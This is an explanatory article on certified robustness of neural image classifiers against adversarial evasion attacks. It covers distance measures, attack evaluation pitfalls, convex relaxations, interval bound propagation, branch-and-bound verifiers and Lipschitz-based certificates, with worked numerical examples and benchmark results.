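# Certified robustness against evasion attacks: proving how far an input lies from a classifier's decision boundary

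## What does a certificate against evasion attacks guarantee?

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning in which researchers try to prove that no small change to a given input can alter a classifier's prediction. A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network usually computes a score for every label and predicts the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where the top two scores tie and the prediction switches from one label to another.

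An evasion attack carries an input across that surface. The attacker leaves the trained classifier alone and alters only what goes into it, often so slightly that a person comparing the two images would see no difference. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the classic case of a small sticker that makes a self-driving car take a stop sign for a yield sign. (Poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data instead, need certificates of their own.)

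Whether a change counts as small depends on how it is measured. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each entry. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a sense of scale for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. An L2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or to shift a thousand pixels by about 8 brightness levels out of 255. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one entry, so an attacker with an L∞ limit can change every pixel at once, provided no pixel changes by more than that limit.

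The L0 distance counts how many entries change and puts no limit on how much each one changes. A sticker is an L0 attack, whereas a shift in the lighting is closer to an L2 or L∞ attack. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) counts a colour pixel once however many of its red, green and blue values differ. Some other researchers count the three values separately, which can triple the measured size of the same attack.

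### Why testing against attacks was not enough

The usual way to test a defence is to attack it. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which small change to the input would increase the classifier's error fastest, makes that change, moves the result back within the allowed distance if it has strayed, and repeats, often hundreds of times. If PGD finds no misclassified input, the defence looks robust. But PGD may have missed one, and the test can't rule that out.

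Poor searches turned out to be common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, whose designers had argued that they would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which disrupted the calculation an attacker uses to decide how to change the input but did not remove the adversarial examples. Some of these defences passed the image through a filter with no usable gradient. The researchers ran the filter normally when computing the prediction and treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient, and this rough approximation was accurate enough to guide the attack. They defeated six of the seven defences completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9% when tested on their own, and partly defeated the seventh.

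The natural remedy was to demand adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test, and by 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence ran some. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then defeated all thirteen recent defences they examined, although almost all had passed adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

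That conclusion now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests whether AI agents can break defences without help, the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences, using models of the Claude Opus 4 generation that newer models have since overtaken. The older problem remains, however. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) deals with defences that add spare "dummy" classes to the classifier's output. A standard attack counts as successful when it pushes the input into a dummy class, even though the defence has not failed. Standard evaluations therefore badly overestimate how robust these defences are.

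Adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly, was one of the empirical defences that held up in the 2018 tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust. But it gives no assurance about attacks that nobody has tried. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small, seemingly robust network. They allowed each pixel in an image of a handwritten eight to change by at most 0.1. PGD, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, found nothing that changed the network's answer, but an exhaustive search of the same region found an image that the network labelled a two.

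A defender has to rule out every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) therefore argued that attackers are already winning an "arms race" in which being fooled even once may have serious consequences, and that the only real way to harden a classifier is to guarantee its behaviour against an opponent who knows everything about it.

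### A lower bound on a distance

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a paper about poisoning, defines a certificate against evasion as a lower bound on the distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary. If the bound is r, no change smaller than r alters the prediction, and r is called the certified radius of that input. This guarantee holds for any attack method, including those not yet invented, regardless of what the attacker knows or how long the search runs.

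An input's true distance from the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. For a large network, this distance is usually unknown. A successful attack with a change of size u proves that the distance is at most u, and a certificate of r proves that it is at least r. Better attacks lower u and better proofs raise r, and if the two meet, the distance is known exactly. A failed attack gives no bound, so the PGD result on the handwritten eight was only weak evidence of robustness.

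For example, a classifier might take an input with two entries, a and b, each between 0 and 4, and predict the sign of the score 3a + 4b − 5. Its decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 5. At the input (3, 4) the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so the prediction is "plus", and an attacker has to lower the score by 20 to reach the boundary.

Under the L2 distance, the shortest path to the boundary lowers a and b in the proportion 3 to 4. Each unit of distance along it lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the boundary is 20/5 = 4 away, at the point (0.6, 0.8). Cohen and colleagues give the general rule that an input's L2 distance to the boundary of a two-class linear classifier is the absolute value of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights.

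Under the L∞ distance, the attacker may lower both entries by the same amount t. This lowers the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the boundary is 20/7, or about 2.86, away. The divisor changes from 5 to 7 because each distance is paired with its own measure of the weights, called the dual norm. For L2 it is the Euclidean length of the weights, and for L∞ it is the sum of their absolute values. Wong and Kolter point out that adapting their own method to a different distance only requires swapping the dual norm.

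In the L0 case, a changed entry can take any permitted value. Setting a to 0 leaves a score of 16 − 5 = 11, and setting b to 0 leaves 9 − 5 = 4. Both scores are still positive, and 0 is the most damaging permitted value for either entry, so no single-entry change flips the answer. Setting both to 0 gives −5, which flips it. The L0 distance is therefore 2, and a certificate can guarantee that the answer survives any change to one entry. This guarantee depends on the permitted range. If b could fall to −2, that change alone would bring the score to −4.

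Suppose that nobody had worked out the exact L2 distance. An attacker tries (0, 0), succeeds, and reports a change of length 5. A prover reasons that a change of length r cannot move either entry by more than r, so it cannot lower the score by more than 7r, and certifies a radius of 20/7, or about 2.86. This bound is valid but loose, because no change of length r moves both entries by the full r. The two results together show that the true distance is between 2.86 and 5. A line of algebra is enough to find the exact distance of 4 in this example, but closing the gap is the hard part for a deep network.

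### Sound, complete, and probably true

For a network with many labels, the same calculation means finding the smallest margin between the predicted label's score and each rival's score anywhere within the permitted distance. If the margin is positive for every rival, the prediction cannot change within that distance. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, uses this formulation, which remains standard in recent work such as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026).

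A certification method is sound if every input it certifies is robust. A sound method is complete if it certifies every robust input. The cautious prover was sound but incomplete. She would have declined to certify robustness to L2 changes of length up to 3.5, although the true distance to the decision boundary is 4. When an incomplete method declines to certify an input, the input may be fragile, or the method's bound may be too loose to show that it is robust.

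Completeness is computationally hard to achieve because finding the exact smallest margin is an NP-complete problem for standard networks. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Li, Xie and Li report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true margin. Most methods therefore compute only a lower bound on it.

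In practice the two can be combined. Gowal and colleagues ran a complete solver on each test image with a ten-minute limit, used a looser bound when time ran out, and counted any image they still could not settle as open to attack. This keeps the published figure sound, though it may understate the network's robustness.

Some certificates are deterministic and hold with certainty. Others are probabilistic, which means they rely on random sampling and have at most a small stated probability of being false. Cohen and colleagues set this limit at 0.1% in most of their experiments. It covers errors from the random sampling used to issue the certificate and is unrelated to an attacker's chance of success against a valid one. The limit applies to each certificate separately, so 10,000 certified inputs could include up to ten false certificates on average.

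### Constant is not the same as correct

A certificate proves that the prediction stays the same, but the prediction may still be wrong. If the input (3, 4) belongs to the class "minus", the classifier above misclassifies it, but the certified radius of 4 is still valid because every permitted input less than 4 away gets the same wrong answer. Even a useless classifier that ignores its input and always answers "cat" has an infinite certified radius everywhere, because it has no decision boundary.

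Researchers report certificates together with accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it gets right with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean accuracy of 0.1% and the same certified accuracy at every radius. Gowal and colleagues consider certified results below this level meaningless. One of the ImageNet classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained has a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. It classifies another 18% of the images correctly but cannot certify them at that radius, though some may well be robust anyway. The share of images that it would classify correctly under every attack of that size lies between its certified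 accuracy and its accuracy under the best attack available.

Measuring either accuracy requires correct labels, which are not available for new inputs once the classifier is deployed. Those inputs may also have been tampered with already. The certificate is still useful because distance is symmetric. If the prediction is constant within distance r of the received image, then an original image less than r away gets the same prediction. Wong and Kolter use this to build a detector that flags any input it cannot certify. It catches every attack within the radius that changed the prediction, but also flags some harmless inputs.

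The main methods appeared within about two years. Wong and Kolter produced deterministic certificates for networks several layers deep by replacing the exact problem with an easier one that never overstates robustness. Gowal and colleagues found that much cruder bounds could do better if the network was trained with them. Lecuyer and colleagues had meanwhile started a separate approach, adding random noise to the classifier's computation, which gave the first certificates at the scale of ImageNet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved a larger radius for the noise-based approach, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that Gaussian noise can guarantee without further knowledge of the classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) kept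 that proof but changed the training, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Later that year Levine and Feizi adapted the approach to the L0 distance by randomly hiding most of the pixels instead of adding noise.

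## How did Wong and Kolter prove that no small change flips a network's prediction?

A certificate has to cover every input within a distance ε of the given one. There are infinitely many of these, so Wong and Kolter treated them as a single set. They computed a region certain to contain every output the network could produce from that set, then checked whether the predicted label had the highest score throughout the region. If it did, no attack within ε could change the prediction.

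The method applies to ReLU networks, in which each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and passes each result through the function relu(t) = max(t, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Weighted sums are easy to bound, but the ReLU is harder because its graph bends at 0.

A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to follow by hand:

f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) − 0.25

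Suppose the network predicts "plus" when f is positive and "minus" otherwise. At x = 0 the score is 1 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the prediction is "plus". To the right of 0, both ReLUs rise at the same rate and the score stays at 0.75. To the left, relu(x) stays at 0 while relu(x + 1) falls, and the score reaches 0 at x = −0.75. The true distance from x = 0 to the decision boundary is therefore 0.75. (With a single input, L2 and L∞ distances are the same.) A certification method has to get as close to 0.75 as it can without using the graph.

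### From reachable outputs to a linear program

Wong and Kolter call the set of all outputs reachable from the permitted inputs the adversarial polytope. In a deep network this set is usually non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two reachable outputs may pass through outputs that no permitted input produces. Finding the smallest margin over this set is the hard problem described in the previous section. Wong and Kolter enclose the set in a larger convex one, where the smallest margin is easy to find. If no point in the larger set changes the prediction, no reachable output does either, so the method is sound. It is incomplete because a point that changes the prediction may lie in the added part, which no permitted input can reach.

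They built the larger set one ReLU at a time. Suppose that a ReLU's input t always lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU always returns t, and if u is at most 0, it always returns 0. Both cases are already linear, so nothing needs approximating. A ReLU is called unstable if its limits lie on either side of 0. For each unstable ReLU, Wong and Kolter replaced the bent graph with a triangle of permitted outputs z:

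z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, and z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

The third condition is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph between l and u.

Every condition is now linear, so minimising the margin between the predicted label's score and a rival's becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem with efficient solvers.

In the example, let x range from −r to r, with r below 1. The input of relu(x + 1) is always positive, so that ReLU equals x + 1 exactly. The input of relu(x) runs from −r to r, so the triangle caps its output at (x + r)/2. Therefore

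f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + r)/2 − 0.25 = 0.75 + x/2 − r/2

The right-hand side is smallest at x = −r, where it equals 0.75 − r. This is positive for every r below 0.75, so the relaxation certifies the full true distance.

Interval bound propagation, a cruder method, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Here relu(x + 1) is at least 1 − r and relu(x) is at most r, so f(x) ≥ (1 − r) − r − 0.25 = 0.75 − 2r, which gives a certified radius of 0.375. This is half the true distance because the bound combines the value of relu(x + 1) at x = −r with the value of relu(x) at x = r, and x can't be both at once. The linear relaxation avoids this error by keeping x in the formula, so that changes in the two relu terms partly cancel.

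These errors compound in deeper networks. Wong and Kolter computed both kinds of bound for a network with random weights and four hidden layers of 100 units. The true range of one output over the permitted inputs was 1.81 to 1.85. The convex relaxation gave a range close to that, while the interval bounds ran from −11.68 to 13.47. Wong and Kolter concluded that interval bounds were of little use for robust classification, which was true for random networks but not for networks trained using those bounds.

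### One backward pass instead of a solver

The linear program has a variable for every unit in the network. Solving it for each image and each rival label is too slow, particularly during training, when the weights change at every step. Wong and Kolter used duality to avoid solving it. Every linear program that minimises something has a dual, a second linear program that maximises something else, and any permissible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A poor solution gives a looser bound, but the certificate is still valid.

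They showed that the dual has the form of the original network run backwards. The computation starts at the margin, with a coefficient of +1 on the predicted label's score and −1 on the rival's, and carries these coefficients back through the layers using the network's own weights. This is almost the same as backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients. A coefficient passes unchanged through a ReLU that is always on, becomes 0 at one that is always off, and is multiplied by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge, at an unstable one.

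When the proof needs a lower limit on an unstable ReLU, any line through 0 with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. Wong and Kolter used u/(u − l), the same slope as for the upper limit, which makes the whole backward pass linear and fast.

The pass ends at the input with a vector of coefficients a, and the bound is

margin ≥ a·x + b − ε‖a‖₁ − s

Here b collects the constants from all the layers, and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. The term s is the penalty from the relaxation. Each unstable ReLU that needs an upper limit adds to s the height of the triangle's upper edge at t = 0 times the size of the coefficient that reached that ReLU.

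In the example, the coefficients are +1 on relu(x + 1) and −1 on relu(x). The backward pass leaves +1 unchanged and halves −1, so a = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The constants add up to b = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The upper edge for relu(x) has height ε/2 at 0, so s = ε/2. The bound is 0.75 − ε/2 − ε/2 = 0.75 − ε, the same as the linear program's.

The term ε‖a‖₁ is the most that an attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can subtract from a·x. Under an L2 limit the most is ε‖a‖₂, the Euclidean length of a times ε, so adapting the method to L2 means putting that norm in its place. This is the swap of dual norms from the two-entry classifier in the previous section, applied to a deep network. (It works only for convex sets of changes, which rules out a direct use for L0.)

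For a fixed ε, the bound either certifies the input or fails to. To get a distance, Wong and Kolter used Newton's method to find the largest ε at which the bound is still non-negative, which took five or six steps per image. This ε is the input's certified radius. In the example, solving 0.75 − ε = 0 gives a radius of 0.75.

The method needs l and u for every ReLU. If they are too far apart, the triangles are large and the bound is weak. For the first layer, the limits follow directly from the weights and ε. For each later layer, Wong and Kolter applied the same backward bound to every unit, once for its lower limit and once for its upper, using the triangles already built for the earlier layers. This step takes the most computation. It requires one pass for every entry of the input and another for every unstable ReLU, so in the worst case the work grows with the square of the number of units.

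### Training the network to be provable

The method proved almost nothing at useful distances when applied to an ordinary network, so Wong and Kolter trained networks to improve the bound. Normal training minimises a loss computed from the network's scores on each training image. They replaced the real margins between those scores with the proven lower bounds. The resulting loss is at least as large as the loss that the worst permitted attack could cause. Gradient descent can reduce it because every step of the bound is differentiable, including the calculation of l and u. Some runs got stuck when they started at the full ε of 0.1, so Wong and Kolter started at 0.05 and raised ε to 0.1 over the first ten passes through the data.

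Training on the bound pushes the decision boundary away from the training images and leads to weights for which the bound is accurate. In the trained network, few ReLUs were unstable, and about 90% of those in the third layer were always off. Wong and Kolter also solved the linear program exactly for comparison. The fast bound nearly matched the exact solution on this network but was much looser on random or normally trained ones.

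Their main experiment used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wong and Kolter also tested their method on Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing in the same format.

| Dataset and training | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD attack | Proven limit on error |
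|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST, robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |

The error of the robust MNIST network under the best possible attack therefore lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. The best earlier upper bound for this task was 35%, from a method limited to two-layer networks. Robust training lowered clean accuracy by 0.73 percentage points on MNIST and more than doubled the clean error on Fashion-MNIST, an early sign of how quickly the loss of accuracy grows on harder images.

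Wong and Kolter also computed the largest provable ε for each test image. For correctly classified images, it was typically about 0.007 under standard training and about 0.1 under robust training, which used ε = 0.1. The 0.007 figure is small partly because the bound is loose on standard networks. PGD fooled the standard network on most images at 0.1, so the typical true distance to the decision boundary is between 0.007 and 0.1.

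The MNIST network took about five hours to train on one graphics card, which Wong and Kolter estimated was between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. They considered the method in its current form completely infeasible for ImageNet.

### Larger networks, and the first L2 results

Within months Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, made the method faster. The slow step computes sums of absolute values over a very large matrix. Instead of building the matrix, they multiplied it by a few random vectors and estimated each sum from the median of the results, so computation grew linearly with the number of units instead of quadratically. Ten random vectors were enough on MNIST, where a pass through the training data then took less than a minute. They used the estimates only for training and could compute the bound exactly at test time, so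 the certificates remained deterministic.

They also extended the backward pass to networks with skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. Their largest network had 107,496 hidden units and 4.2 million weights, and each pass through the training data took 28 minutes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this network had a clean accuracy of 68.3% and a certified accuracy of 53.9% against L∞ changes of 2/255. The best earlier certified accuracy at that distance was 20%.

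For L2, Wong and colleagues changed the norm as described above and chose radii meant to enclose roughly the same volume as their L∞ limits. At an L2 distance of 36/255, or about 0.14, the same type of network had a clean accuracy of 61.2% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 52.0%. That distance is enough to change one colour value of one pixel by 36 brightness levels out of 255. On MNIST they used a radius of 1.58, nearly half the smallest distance between any two digits in the dataset, and certified 44.5% of the images with their large network. Cohen and colleagues set out to beat these results, among others, with random noise.

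The headline figures in the same paper are better than these, but they come from cascades, and a small change may still flip a cascade's certified prediction. A cascade is a sequence of networks, each trained on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. A new image gets its label from the first network that certifies it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this appeared to raise certified accuracy from 53.9% to 63.6%. But suppose network A cannot certify an image and network B certifies it as a cat. An attacker may be able to shift the image slightly so that network A certifies it as a dog. The cascade's answer then changes from cat to dog, although both networks' certificates are valid. The figures for single networks do not have this problem.

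### Why cruder bounds trained better networks

Gowal and colleagues went back to the interval bounds that Wong and Kolter had dismissed. These bounds require only the midpoint and half-width of each unit's range, so bounding a whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice. The bounds are too loose to be useful on a random network, but training can change the network until they are tight enough.

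The one-input example shows how this is possible. The network g(x) = 0.75 − relu(−x) is positive exactly when x is greater than −0.75, so it makes the same prediction as f for every input. For x between −r and r, relu(−x) lies between 0 and r, so the interval lower bound on g is 0.75 − r. Intervals certify the full distance of 0.75 for g but only half of it for f, because g has no pair of ReLUs that cancel each other out. Training on interval bounds steers the weights towards arrangements like g.

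Interval training worked far better than its loose bounds suggested. On MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.3, the best single network that Wong and colleagues trained had a certified accuracy of 56.9%. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report that a later, carefully tuned run of interval training reaches 93.8%. They note that training with tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results. To explain this, they cite earlier findings that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise, and that interval training makes the intervals themselves more accurate. This looks like a difficulty with optimisation rather than an inherent limit of tighter relaxations. De Palma points to recent evidence that tighter relaxations allow a network to represent more, and to attempts to make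 them easier to train with.

Pure interval training substantially reduces clean accuracy, so the leading methods now combine it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the loss on a PGD attack and the loss from interval bounds. SABR computes intervals for only a small part of the permitted region, a box around an adversarial example. Neither objective is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, which comes from a separate verifier that runs after training.

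Melis and colleagues add a teacher network that has only been through adversarial training. The student learns to give the same probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, while interval bounds keep the student's robustness provable. For changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher classified 88.7% of clean images correctly and 72.4% under a strong set of attacks, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. The student classified 79.2% of clean images correctly and 68.4% under attack, and the verifier certified 65.1%. The student was therefore about four points less robust to known attacks than the teacher, but nearly all of its remaining robustness was proven.

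The table below compares the best certified-training results of 2026 with earlier ones, for single ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes. The last row comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report that includes networks Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP.

| Source of network | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified |
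|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 68.3% | 53.9% | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| Interval training, tuned later | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| De Palma | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Ladner and colleagues | 83.5% | 66.0% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

At 2/255 both columns have improved a great deal. At 8/255 the newer methods have recovered clean accuracy, but their certified accuracy is only about half a point higher than that of plain interval training. Stronger verifiers also account for some of the gains, so the table does not isolate the effect of training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) warns that an influential benchmark of these methods tuned each one to a single compromise between clean and certified accuracy, often favouring the latter, which markedly reduced clean accuracy on some datasets.

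### The limit of one triangle per ReLU

Better slopes and better values of l and u can tighten the relaxation only so far. Changing the constant in the example from 0.25 to 1.2 is enough to show the limit:

h(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) − 1.2

The difference between the two ReLUs is at most 1, so h is at most −0.2 and the classifier predicts "minus" for every input. A perfect method would therefore certify any radius.

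At x = 0, Wong and Kolter's backward pass certifies a radius of only 0.4 because its slope is fixed. It replaces relu(x) with its lower limit x/2, which is too low when x is positive. Choosing the best slope for each radius, or solving the linear program outright, raises the certified radius to 1.4 but no further. At x = 0 the real value of relu(x + 1) is 1, but once r exceeds 1, its triangle allows values up to (1 + r)/2, which is 1.2 at r = 1.4. The limits l and u are already exact and the triangle is already the smallest convex region around the graph, so any method that relaxes each ReLU separately into a convex region fails beyond 1.4.

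It doesn't capture how the two ReLUs change together, but splitting the problem into two cases does. If x is at least 0, both ReLUs are on and h is exactly −0.2. If x is at most 0, relu(x) is 0 and relu(x + 1) is at most 1, so h is at most −0.2. The two cases cover every x, so they prove the result for every radius.

Complete verifiers apply this idea systematically through a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a quick bound for the whole region. If that bound is not good enough to prove robustness, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU is on and one where it is off. It computes a new bound for each case, drops the cases it has proved, and splits the rest again. Meanwhile, it searches for a real adversarial example, which would show that the input is not robust. With n unstable ReLUs there can be as many as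 2ⁿ cases, so the procedure always finishes in principle but may take too long to be practical. Better bounds let the verifier prove cases earlier, with fewer splits.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, developed directly from the 2018 approach. It carries linear bounds through the network much as Wong and Kolter did, but adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent instead of fixing them. It also includes the on/off decisions in the same calculation, adds constraints that exclude impossible combinations, and runs on graphics cards. De Palma reports that the best branch-and-bound systems have all come to use fast linear bounds of this kind.

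### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Thirteen tools competed in the latest verification competition, in July 2026. Each task in the main track consisted of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The tasks covered aircraft control and power grids as well as image classification. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. It gave one incorrect answer. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 tasks and gave no incorrect answers.

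The organisers' results also roughly indicate how much the splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds with adjustable slopes, without case-splitting. It produced 544 proofs in the main track. Of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, which excluded every image that basic linear bounds could certify, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

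How large a network can be verified depends on the property to be proved. Verifiers once took from seconds to days per property on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and they never settled some of the properties. Three tools have now settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each. For residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 tasks. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it. Some of those properties allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. But the 18 properties were selected, so proving them does not establish a certified accuracy over a whole test set. Transformers are harder to verify, and the two networks in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark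 for image classification were kept to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights.

Certified accuracies still come from much smaller classifiers. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks, using 10,000 test images for each. The networks had a standard seven-layer design, widened in some cases, and were trained on CIFAR-10 or on TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time.

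Those unfinished attempts matter when comparing networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard-width network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with another 6.6% of images unsettled, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3%, with 14.3% unsettled, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may well be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

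## How does limiting a network's sensitivity certify an L2 distance?

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can run for 1,000 seconds on one image without determining whether the network's classification of it is robust. If a network has a known limit on its sensitivity, calculating its scores for the image once is enough to certify an L2 distance within which the classification can't change.

The most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input is its Lipschitz constant. A two-class score f has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

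|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖₂

If x′ lies on the decision boundary, f(x′) = 0 and the inequality becomes |f(x)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖₂, so the boundary is at least |f(x)|/K away from x. For the linear score 3a + 4b − 5, K is 5 and the score at (3, 4) is 20, so the certified distance is 4. This equals the true distance because a linear score falls at rate K along the whole shortest path to the boundary. A network's score usually falls more slowly for part of the way, so the certified distance is smaller than the true one.

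With several classes, let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, treated as one vector. An attacker who moves the input by r moves that vector by at most Lr. The most efficient way to close the gap between the top score and a rival is to lower one and raise the other equally, by Lr/√2 each, which closes the gap by √2Lr. If M is the margin between the top two scores, the prediction is therefore constant within a distance of

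M/(√2L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved this rule and built a training method on it. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and L is 1. The margin is 2, so the certified radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. In the worst case at that distance, the scores become 4, 4 and 1.

A large margin does not guarantee a large distance to the decision boundary if L is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) plots the margin around a CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but it fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which certified a radius of about 0.24.

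### Why multiplying the layers' constants is loose

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a shallow ReLU network, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025). The usual substitute is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. For a layer of weighted sums, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so its constant is 1. The product is an upper bound on the network's constant because no layer can enlarge a change by a factor greater than its own constant.

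The one-input network from the previous section shows how much this can lose:

f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) − 0.25

The first layer turns x into the pair (x + 1, x). A change of 1 in x changes both entries by 1, so the pair moves by √2. The last layer subtracts the second entry from the first, which can enlarge a change by another factor of √2. The product of the two factors is 2, which certifies a radius of 0.375 at x = 0, where the score is 0.75. But the slope of f is never steeper than 1, so the true constant is 1, which certifies the full distance of 0.75.

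The two factors of √2 never combine fully, because the last layer enlarges a change most when one entry rises and the other falls, whereas the first layer always moves both entries the same way. When both ReLUs are on, the last layer cancels the first layer's change completely. The equivalent network g(x) = 0.75 − relu(−x) has one weight of −1 before its ReLU and another after it, so their product is 1, which certifies the full 0.75.

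In a deep network, the slack in each layer's bound multiplies. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the effect on the MNIST network that Wong and Kolter had used. After ordinary training, the product of the layers' bounds was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. They then trained the network with √2cL added to every score except the correct one, where c is the desired radius and L is the product of the bounds, so the training loss was low only if the correct score exceeded the others by enough to certify c. This reduced the product to 1.42 times the steepest slope and raised the median certified radius to 1.02, slightly more than 0.97, the median size of the changes that had fooled the ordinary network.

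LipSDP calculates a tighter bound on the network's sensitivity by using semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, to account for how the layers interact. In the version by ul Abdeen and colleagues, the time for the optimisation step grows with the cube of the number of activation units. Another option is a local constant, which limits the slope only near the input in question but requires a new calculation for every input.

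Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, argued that a global Lipschitz constant need not certify less than a local one. If a classifier has a certified radius of ε at two inputs with different labels, those inputs must be more than 2ε apart, so one can draw a new boundary midway between inputs with different labels and use the distance to it as the score. That score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and certifies a radius of ε at each of these inputs. This proves that such a classifier exists, but training may not find it.

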